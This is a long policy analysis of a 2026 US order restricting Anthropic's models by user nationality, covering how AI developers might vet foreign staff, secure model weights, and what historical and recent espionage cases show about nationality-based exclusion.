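Lutnick could have based his order on what users asked the model to do rather than on their nationality. Anthropic couldn't see its users' passports, but its filters already examined their requests. The letter could have required a licence only for versions of Fable 5 that still answered the kind of request in Amazon's report. Anthropic could then have complied by sending every request about software security to an older model, though this would have inconvenienced many programmers.

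The table sets out how an official might have used the time.

| Dates | Narrower step | What it would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 June | Give Anthropic the evidence in writing, restrict only security requests, and exempt its own staff | Fable 5 stays available for other work, and foreign engineers can help with the repair |
| 12 to 14 June | Suspend only those Mythos 5 partners whose links to China worry officials | Other organisations keep using the model to defend their networks |
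| 15 to 19 June | Have CAISI try the same tasks on Fable 5 and on models already available to the public | Officials learn whether the bypass gives attackers anything new |
| 20 to 26 June | Test Anthropic's improved filter and consult the State, Defense and Energy departments | The final decision no longer rests on one company's warning |
| 27 to 30 June | Let the order expire, or renew it with written reasons and conditions for lifting it | Anthropic and its customers know what has to happen next |

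This order would have had legal problems too, because it would still treat remote use as an export. A voluntary agreement would have avoided those problems, and the government could have held the letter in reserve in case Anthropic refused. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic had already refused once, so an order may have been necessary by that Friday evening.

The narrower order would also have been riskier if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, because a filter might have missed some dangerous requests. In that case, an official could reasonably have suspended Fable 5 for everyone for a few days while CAISI checked. Even then, an order limited to foreigners would have been poorly suited to the risk, because a company that could tell which users were foreign would have kept the model available to American criminals.

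## Screening foreign staff inside an AI developer

The June order covered Anthropic's foreign engineers as well as its customers. A developer can't easily tell which of its users are American, but it knows far more about its employees, because American employers must check that every new hire is allowed to work in the United States. It can also monitor what employees do and change what they can access.

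A developer has more precise options than a ban. It can list what is worth stealing, identify which jobs need access to each item, decide who may hold those jobs, and vet those people. It can then limit what each person can copy, log how they use their access, and review it when their duties or circumstances change.

### Assets and the jobs that need them

| Asset | Who needs it | What the job requires | What the developer can withhold |
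|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Engineers who run the computers that train and serve models | Moving, storing and backing up the files | Any copy outside those computers |
| Training code and methods | Researchers and engineers | Reading and changing the parts they work on | The rest of the code, and the settings for the largest training runs |
| Unreleased models | Much of the technical staff | Sending requests and reading answers | The weights, and versions without safeguards |
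| Weapons-related tests | A small team of testers | The questions, a model without safeguards, and the full results | Nothing from the team, but colleagues need only a summary |

Few people need to handle the weights. A researcher can study a model's behaviour over an internal connection without being able to copy them. Suppose 400 employees can copy the weights, mostly because nobody removed their permission after an old project. If the developer cuts that number to 40, it becomes safer without judging anyone's loyalty, and it has 360 fewer people to vet for the most sensitive access.

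Foreign testers need separate treatment even if they never handle the weights. Khawam and Schnabel point out that testing whether a model can help with a chemical or biological weapon could release controlled information to the tester, so a foreign tester may need a deemed-export licence.

### What a developer may ask about nationality

In most cases, an AI developer cannot legally reserve its sensitive jobs for American citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject or dismiss citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status. None of them is a foreign person under export law, so a company can comply with the EAR without turning them away or getting deemed-export licences for them.

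The Act makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate. For example, a company can require citizenship for a job that needs a security clearance under a Pentagon contract, but it can't extend that requirement to its other jobs just for convenience.

People on work visas have less protection, because the Act's ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't cover them. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, and it covers assignments as well as hiring. A developer that let French visa holders work on an unreleased model and refused Chinese ones would risk a lawsuit, unless an export rule or a government security programme required the distinction.

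In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had limited a document-review project to US citizens. The firm had misunderstood ITAR, the rules on military technology, which treat permanent residents and refugees much as they treat citizens.

General Motors paid $365,000 in a similar settlement in 2023. It had combined its export check with its check of new employees' right to work, and demanded foreign passports from permanent residents. The safer procedure is to verify everyone's right to work in the same way, then ask separately about export status where a job involves controlled technology.

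Enforcement also depends on who runs the Justice Department. In August 2023, the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly cited export law as the reason. In February 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped the case. The law did not change, and a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

### Excluding people by country

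According to Khawam and Schnabel's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond of Crackdown*, members of the administration had suggested barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, a much broader exclusion than export law required. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. Ten days later, the letter to Anthropic had much the same effect, but only for two of the company's models.

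Albergotti (2026) warned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the same rule reached other developers, developing frontier models might become illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully with the government for hiring the best people from anywhere.

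Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington the same weekend, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

US nuclear laboratories have long combined checks on the person with restrictions by country. Employees need a clearance to see Restricted Data, and normally only citizens can get one. Investigators examine the applicant's conduct, finances and foreign contacts, and even a citizen can fail this check. Foreign scientists can do unclassified work, with checks that depend on their country and the subject of the work. The Energy Department's list of sensitive countries has included friendly ones such as Israel, and in 2025 the department added South Korea.

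A December 2024 law set a stricter rule for the weapons laboratories, barring citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from areas closed to the public unless the Energy Secretary grants a waiver. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found that the national laboratories gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

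A rule based on nationality misses Americans who receive money from a foreign government. Dabbar (2022), a former Energy Department official, wrote in *How the Chinese Communist Party Steals U.S. Technology* that foreign institutions, including Chinese ones, periodically pay Americans for research. The article was included in the papers for a Senate hearing on the laboratories in February 2025. In 2019 the Energy Department barred its staff and contractors, whatever their nationality, from recruitment programmes run by certain governments.

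An AI developer can copy only part of this system. It can't issue clearances, and its work is harder to divide into secret and open. A nuclear laboratory can put a weapons office and a climate research group in separately fenced areas, but the model that helps an AI developer's engineer fix a program may also be able to answer a weapons tester's questions.

Even agencies that do little classified work have become less welcoming to foreign scientists. Dave (2026) reports in *Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists* that NIST, the US standards agency, was taking steps that could drive them away.

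### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

Khawam and Schnabel want developers to adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors, chip companies and universities already use. These written plans set out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS expects them to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

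Under their proposal, the depth of vetting depends on the harm an employee could do:

- Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests would go through a review of their contacts abroad.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny. For the most sensitive roles, developers could adapt the government's guidelines for security clearances, use a detailed questionnaire and keep checking people after they start.

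The review of contacts draws on an ITAR exemption, section 126.18, under which nationality alone doesn't bar a person from military technology. The employer looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties. The exemption covers foreign companies that already have permission to receive the technology. An American developer can ask the same questions but would still need a licence where the rules require one.

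Licences would remain a particular problem for Chinese staff, because BIS's exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover them. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the developer has to keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. ITAR is stricter, since the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel therefore accept that a developer may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but they would let those employees use models for other work.

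State law also makes it hard to vet candidates confidentially. Many developers are based in California, where an employer that buys a background report from an investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate request a copy. A spy who reads the report can learn what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

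Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a small set of sensitive jobs. Either change would protect investigators' sources, but it would leave an innocent employee with little chance to correct a mistake, such as a record that belongs to someone with the same name. An independent official who could review the evidence and hear appeals would reduce that risk, but the proposal doesn't include one.

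The proposal also focuses on foreign persons, because deemed-export rules apply to them. A developer that followed it literally would put a Canadian with access to the weights through a deep review, but not a permanent resident in the same job. The reasoning about harm doesn't require this difference, so a developer could apply the same tiers to everyone.

### What the government has offered

Trump had offered developers some help about a week before the June letter. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. Officials may share threat intelligence, simulate attacks in joint exercises, improve data-centre security and help with "personnel vetting".

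Government help could be valuable because intelligence agencies hold information that private investigators can't get. If an engineer's business partner is a front for a foreign spy service, the developer may have no other way to find out. But the memorandum lists vetting as only one of several kinds of help officials may offer. It doesn't say whom they should vet, what they should look for or how an employee could challenge the result, and it gives companies no enforceable right to help.

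The deadline passed in early October 2026, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting scheme for developers' staff. Some companies may also hesitate to give employees' details to agencies they are in dispute with, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon.

The Super Intelligence Force could recommend something firmer. Trump announced this group of officials on 4 October to coordinate AI strategy and gave it 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. Its leaders have talked mostly about other matters. Jay Clayton, the chair, told an interviewer that companies must take responsibility for harm their AI systems do, and called companies' incident reporting a central priority, according to MeriTalk (2026). The group's reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require developers to report security breaches to the government,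 according to Hindustan Times.

In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair, discussed outside security audits and ways for officials to verify companies' claims. Clayton said that companies and the government both "need to be wary" of spying, according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). Neither man appears to have said which foreigners may work at a developer or how companies should vet them.

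Both are well placed to do so. As director of national intelligence, Clayton oversees the government's security clearance rules. Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees checks on whether people are suitable for federal jobs.

The Justice Department has set up a task force to stop foreign states and others from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department also enforces the law against citizenship discrimination, so a developer could have to answer to one part of it for a leak and to another for how it tried to prevent one.

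### How many honest people a check flags

Even a fairly good check produces mostly false alarms when insiders are rare. If a hypothetical developer has 1,000 foreign employees, two of whom secretly work for another government, a check that catches half of all insiders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would, on average, flag one insider and about 50 innocent employees.

The check catches one of the two insiders and also flags about 50 of the 998 honest employees, so each person flagged has roughly a 2 per cent chance of being an insider. Passing the check is weak evidence of honesty, since it only lowers an employee's chance of being an insider from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 950.

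American nuclear laboratories faced the same problem with lie detectors. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) describes a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail nearly 1,600 honest employees. Making the test less sensitive, so that only about 40 honest employees failed, would let eight of the ten spies pass.

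Suppose the developer checks only staff from a rival country. If 200 of its 1,000 foreign employees come from there, and one of the two insiders is among them, those employees are four times as likely to be insiders as the other foreign employees. The check now flags only about ten honest people, but it has just a 50% chance of catching the insider in that group and no chance of catching the other.

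Limiting the check by role makes false alarms easier to handle. If 50 foreign employees can copy the weights, the check wrongly flags two or three of them, few enough for the company to interview each one carefully. The check doesn't cover insiders in other jobs, but they can't copy the weights.

The consequences of a flag matter as much as the error rate. If the company dismisses all 51 people on its list, it punishes about 50 honest people to remove one insider. If it asks follow-up questions first, most of the honest people only spend an afternoon answering them. A real developer would also have to make this choice without knowing its check's success rate, because its records don't identify the insiders who passed.

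### Limits on what staff can copy

Technical limits don't require a company to guess who is disloyal. The research organisation RAND set out a widely used scale for them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each security level describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional criminals who look for easy targets.
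- **SL3:** organised crime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** most operations by the world's most capable state hackers.
- **SL5:** those states' top-priority operations.

The security level needed to stop an insider depends on how much outside support they have. SL3 should stop an engineer who steals the weights to sell them, but stopping one with a foreign intelligence service's tools and advice may require SL4 or SL5. RAND's researchers thought SL5 would take years to reach and would probably need government help. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access and setting up a programme to detect insider threats.

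Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's scale to recommend stronger security for more dangerous models. It recommends at least SL2 for a model that could give serious help with a cyberattack, and a higher level for one that could automate AI research.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights. Anthropic also restricted how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy one terabyte of weights, which would give the security team time to notice.

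Shortly before that standard came into force, Anthropic amended its safety policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. These were people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The company therefore promised protection against most of its staff, but not against the small group best placed to steal the weights. Careful vetting matters most for that group, because its members may be able to get round the technical limits.

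The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI let staff discuss some projects only with colleagues who had permission to know about them. This practice, called information tenting, limits how much each person learns, which restrictions on file transfers can't do. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection.

### Logs and changes in circumstances

Ordinary access logs record who opened which file. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a developer should also record what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer. An employee could obtain weapon instructions from a model without opening a document. Records of the answers would also help the developer report a violation accurately.

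Employees may use internal AI tools for other kinds of snooping. In the recorder case, the FBI said in its complaint that the engineer had used an AI agent for about a month to look up meeting-room calendars, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A log of such requests can help investigators afterwards, but it prevents harm only if someone recognises the pattern in time.

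Close monitoring can also discourage staff from raising concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and they published a letter about how they were dismissed. An employee who knows the company records every question may hesitate to ask a model about a possible safety problem. A developer can reduce that fear by keeping the logs away from line managers and requiring a written reason to open them.

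An employee's access also has to change when her job or circumstances change. An engineer who is promoted may gain new permissions while keeping her old ones, so the old ones should expire on the day she moves. A green card or a new citizenship can change whether an employee needs an export licence. Sudden debt, unexplained travel or a resignation can justify another review, although each usually has an innocent explanation.

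Cutting off all of a suspected employee's access at once warns them and may ruin an investigation, so it isn't always best. OpenAI restricted its engineer's access in stages before suspending it, and coordinated his dismissal with the FBI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). This approach would be riskier with someone who could copy the model weights. A developer would do better to remove that permission first, perhaps under the pretext of maintenance, and leave email and building access in place until investigators are ready.

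### Four policies compared

| Policy | What it catches | What it misses | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreign persons | Every insider who is a foreign person, along with every honest one | Citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum | Some administration officials, according to The Information |
| Exclude nationals of named rivals | Insiders who hold one of the listed nationalities | Citizens of other countries who work for a rival | Congress, for the nuclear weapons laboratories |
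| Vet everyone in sensitive roles | People with suspicious contacts, hidden payments or false answers, whatever their passport | Insiders with clean records, and those recruited later unless checks continue | The Energy Department, for access to Restricted Data; Khawam and Schnabel, for foreign staff |
| Rely on technical limits alone | Large or unusual transfers by anyone | Knowledge that people remember, and abuse by those who run the controls | No prominent advocate, though developers publish more about these limits than about vetting |

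The best argument for excluding nationals of rival states is that vetting can't detect future coercion. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure an engineer's parents. An engineer who has done nothing wrong has no suspicious payments or lies for an investigator to find. A company can reasonably ask why it should give that person a copy of its most valuable file when others could do the job.

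Khawam and Schnabel's review covers continuing contacts, so it would include the engineer's parents. Many Chinese citizens abroad have close family in China, so if the developer treated every such tie as disqualifying, its vetting would exclude nearly the same people as a ban. The two policies differ only if the reviewer weighs the details, such as whether a relative works for the security services or the engineer has business interests in China. The review could also catch an American with an undeclared Chinese consulting contract, whom a ban on rival nationals would not cover.

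A developer would do best to apply technical limits to everyone and to vet anyone, including citizens, whose job lets them move the weights or switch off safeguards. It should exclude people by nationality only where an export rule or a government contract requires it. This would cost more than banning the few foreigners in those jobs, because the company would have to investigate its American staff too. But it would put most of the effort into the few jobs from which someone could steal a whole model, and it would let the company keep most of its foreign researchers.

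## Whether excluding foreigners has prevented leaks

A ban on foreign staff prevents a leak only if it covers the person who would have been responsible and the secret would not have leaked another way. Past spying cases are the best available test of both conditions, although there are few of them and some are still in court.

### Spies in the atomic bomb project

Klaus Fuchs is the strongest nuclear case for excluding foreigners. He joined the Communist Party in his native Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. Rudolf Peierls hired him for the British bomb project in 1941, and he became a British subject the next year. MI5, Britain's security service, had a 1934 report from the German consulate in Bristol that he was a communist, but gave it little weight because the accusation came from Nazi officials. Britain cleared him, and General Groves accepted the clearance.

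Fuchs reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the design. Decoded Soviet messages led investigators to him in 1949, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

A rule admitting only American citizens would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but it would not have stopped him from spying, because he had been passing on British research since 1941. The American cut-off of 1946 is probably the clearest example of exclusion limiting a leak. Fuchs kept meeting Soviet contacts after he returned to Britain that year, but the cut-off left him with much less new American work to report.

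Alan Nunn May was British by birth, and Britain had cleared him. In 1945 he gave Soviet military intelligence in Canada a report on his work and tiny samples of uranium. A British court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The United States could have kept him out of its Chicago laboratory, which he visited in 1944, but he worked in Montreal on a project that Britain and Canada ran.

A ban on foreigners would not have kept out Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were both born in New York and worked at Los Alamos with American clearance. Hall, a physicist who arrived at 18, offered the Soviet Union information on implosion because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s. Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on rough sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosives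 and received a 15-year sentence.

More American spies have come to light since. George Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and returned in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him and sent him to work at plants that made materials for the bomb. His role became widely known in 2007, when Russia honoured him posthumously. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another American spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer.

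### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In 1951, the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviets 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway puts the saving at one to two years in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied the American design, but Soviet scientists were also working on a design of their own, which they tested in September 1951. It was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful. Holloway therefore reasons that designing a bomb without American help would have delayed them, though not for long.

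The Soviet programme was also short of uranium, which it needed to make plutonium and could not get from stolen designs. In 1945 Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. A colleague later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, thought the find had saved about a year. The captured uranium may have helped the programme nearly as much as all its spies did.

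The estimate assumes that Soviet leaders would have started the project at about the same time without intelligence. They might not have, since early reports from Britain helped persuade them to take the bomb seriously. The estimate also depends on how much Soviet scientists relied on what the spies sent. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), stresses that the scientists had to check the material, partly because it might have been a trick, and that checking took up some of the time that copying saved.

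Holloway's figure covers all the spies together, so it is a poor measure of what excluding Fuchs would have achieved. Hall had also described implosion, so the Soviet Union would still have had part of the information, but two independent reports that agreed were easier to trust than one. Keeping Fuchs out of Los Alamos might have delayed the Soviet bomb by some months, but nobody can say how many.

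### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019, and he became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He was therefore no longer a foreign person under export law when he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. He continued for about a year (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the dates in the indictment).

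The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. While still at Google, Ding attended investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his identity card so he would seem to be in the office while he was in China.

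In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, months after the uploads ended.

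The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The government can impose sanctions without proving a crime to a jury, so the sanctions don't revive the espionage charges.

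A ban on Chinese citizens would have stopped Ding, while a ban on foreign persons would have kept him out in 2019 but let him apply again after he got his green card. Technical limits failed to stop him. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

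Abdulrahman Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and no court has found that he did anything wrong. He is a Saudi citizen who received a green card in 2020, according to a Fortune story relayed by UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Because he already had a green card when OpenAI hired him in July 2025, he was not a foreign person under export law while he worked there.

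Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to the complaint, as described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder around 30 September plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

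Prosecutors have since widened their allegations in a November filing, described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. They said his computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, many about possible trade secrets, and that he had sorted the files by date and apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. They also said he was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the recordings ran to more than 160 hours and included at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government.

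Prosecutors said in an October filing that an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). They also pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh. The day after his arrest, prosecutors said, his wife and infant son flew out on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).

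Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. One of his lawyers called the allegations out of character and said the ticket was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character,'*). He had an interview for American citizenship scheduled for 6 November. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Geo News, 2026, *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device*).

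Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October but ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case before him was not, at that point, about spying, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for another government. At the release hearing, they said they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

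The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. A hearing on the request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026), though the defence plans to seek a delay.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States in AI. He has also said that state-sponsored espionage is real, but Asianet Newsable points out that he did not call this case an example of it.

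If the allegations are true, a ban on all non-citizens would have stopped Alfozan, but a ban only on citizens of rival states such as China and Russia would not have, because Saudi Arabia is an American partner. According to Antena 3, OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, which would have worked equally well against an American.

### Americans and allies in other recent cases

In July 2025 Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from a research company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department said he had copied more than 3,600 files, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. The case concerned military technology rather than AI. Like Ding, Gong had applied to Chinese talent programmes, but he was already an American citizen.

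Peter Williams, an Australian who managed a business making hacking tools for the US government and its allies, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing at least eight components of those tools, which he had sold to a Russian broker. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, so a policy of sharing with allies first would have treated him as one of the safer foreigners.

In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, an American and a Saudi, with helping the Saudi government spy on its critics, according to Fortune (2019). In 2022, a jury convicted the American, Ahmad Abouammo, who is also a citizen of Lebanon. The Saudi, Ali Alzabarah, flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial. The case involved information about users rather than technology.

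Engineers can also take secrets to a competitor in the same country. In a 2025 lawsuit, Elon Musk's company xAI claimed that one of its first engineers had admitted in writing to stealing secrets, and that he meant to take them to OpenAI (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). Apple alleges that OpenAI stole at least 481 trade secrets about hardware and other matters (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*). OpenAI has accused Apple of theft in return, and neither side has proved its claims (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026). These disputes are little evidence of foreign spying, but they show that companies' secrets can be at risk whenever staff change jobs.

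### The cases compared

The table covers the cases where the person's nationality is known. The last two columns assume that the technology's owner had enforced a strict ban from the start. For the bomb, the owner is the United States.

| Person | Nationality and status | Rule and vetting | What they passed on or took | Result in court | Would a ban on all non-citizens have stopped it? | Would a ban on rivals' citizens have stopped it? |
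|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born, British from 1942 | Wartime secrecy; cleared by Britain | Design of the plutonium bomb | Convicted | At Los Alamos, but not in Britain | No |
| Alan Nunn May | British | Wartime secrecy; cleared by Britain | Report and uranium samples | Convicted | In Chicago, but not in Montreal | No |
| Theodore Hall | American | Wartime secrecy; cleared by the United States | Information on implosion | Never charged | No | No |
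| David Greenglass | American | Wartime secrecy; cleared by the United States | Sketches of explosive moulds | Convicted | No | No |
| George Koval | American-born, later also a Soviet citizen | Wartime secrecy; cleared by the United States | Information on producing bomb materials | Never charged | No | Only if it covered dual citizens |
| Linwei Ding | Chinese, with a green card | Company secrecy; hired by Google | Designs for AI chips and systems | Convicted of theft, acquitted by the judge of espionage, appealing | Yes | Yes |
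| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Saudi, with a green card | Company secrecy; hired by OpenAI | Allegedly, recordings of meetings | Awaiting trial | Yes, if the charge is true | No |
| Chenguang Gong | American and Chinese | Company secrecy; hired by a research company | Designs for military sensors | Pleaded guilty | No | Only if it covered dual citizens |
| Peter Williams | Australian | Company secrecy; hired by a defence contractor | Parts of hacking tools | Pleaded guilty | Yes | No |
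| Ahmad Abouammo | American and Lebanese | Company privacy rules; hired by Twitter | Data on Saudi critics | Convicted | No | No |
| Ali Alzabarah | Saudi | Company privacy rules; hired by Twitter | Allegedly, data on Saudi critics | Charged, but left the country | Yes, if the charge is true | No |

Ding is the only one whom a ban on rivals' citizens would clearly have stopped. Extending the ban to dual citizens would also have stopped Gong and perhaps Koval, though he hid his years in the Soviet Union. A ban on all non-citizens would have stopped more of them, but most employers can't legally apply one to permanent residents. Alfozan was a permanent resident when OpenAI hired him, and so was Ding when he took the files.

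### Why the cases don't give a rate

There isn't enough data to tell whether foreign staff are more likely to leak than citizens, because figures aren't available for how many people in each group had access or how many leaked.

About two dozen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, Fuchs, is known to have been a spy. That is about 4 per cent, while the known American spies were a far smaller share of several thousand staff. The British group is too small to give a precise rate. With one spy among 24 people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1 to 21 per cent, and a single different hiring decision would have changed the British figure to zero.

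The same calculation is even less useful for AI. According to Antena 3, Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee. If a jury convicts him, the conviction rate among the company's Saudi employees in that period will be 100 percent, but an employer could not use a rate based on one person to judge the next Saudi applicant.

Developers rarely publish how many people have access to their secrets, let alone those people's nationalities. The Senate Intelligence Committee has counted the foreign citizens with access to the national laboratories, but there is no matching count of leaks.

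The number of leakers is uncertain too. Hall's spying became public only after half a century, and Seborer's after more than 70 years. Companies can also keep quiet about a case. A former Twitter executive told BuzzFeed News that the company's top lawyer had ordered him never to talk about what happened with Alzabarah (*How Saudi Arabia Infiltrated Twitter*).

Investigators also find more cases where they look harder. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran a programme called the China Initiative to pursue theft that benefited China. Such a programme would turn up more cases with Chinese links even if other leaks were just as common. Leaks that a ban prevents leave no cases to count, so the record can't rule out that existing restrictions have prevented many.

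### Leaks that need no foreign employee

Excluding foreign staff does not protect against outside hackers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and an intelligence service with more patience might have reached more valuable files.

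A rival can also distil a model by training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so a restriction by country was already in place.

Outsiders trusted with model weights have leaked them. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral also leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Sharing with allies first carries this risk in particular, since each partner that receives weights has staff who could leak them.

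Finally, governments and companies publish a great deal themselves. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb project had worked. It left out the bomb's design but revealed which ways of making bomb fuel had succeeded, and Soviet publishers soon issued a translation. AI developers publish research papers, and some release the weights of whole models.

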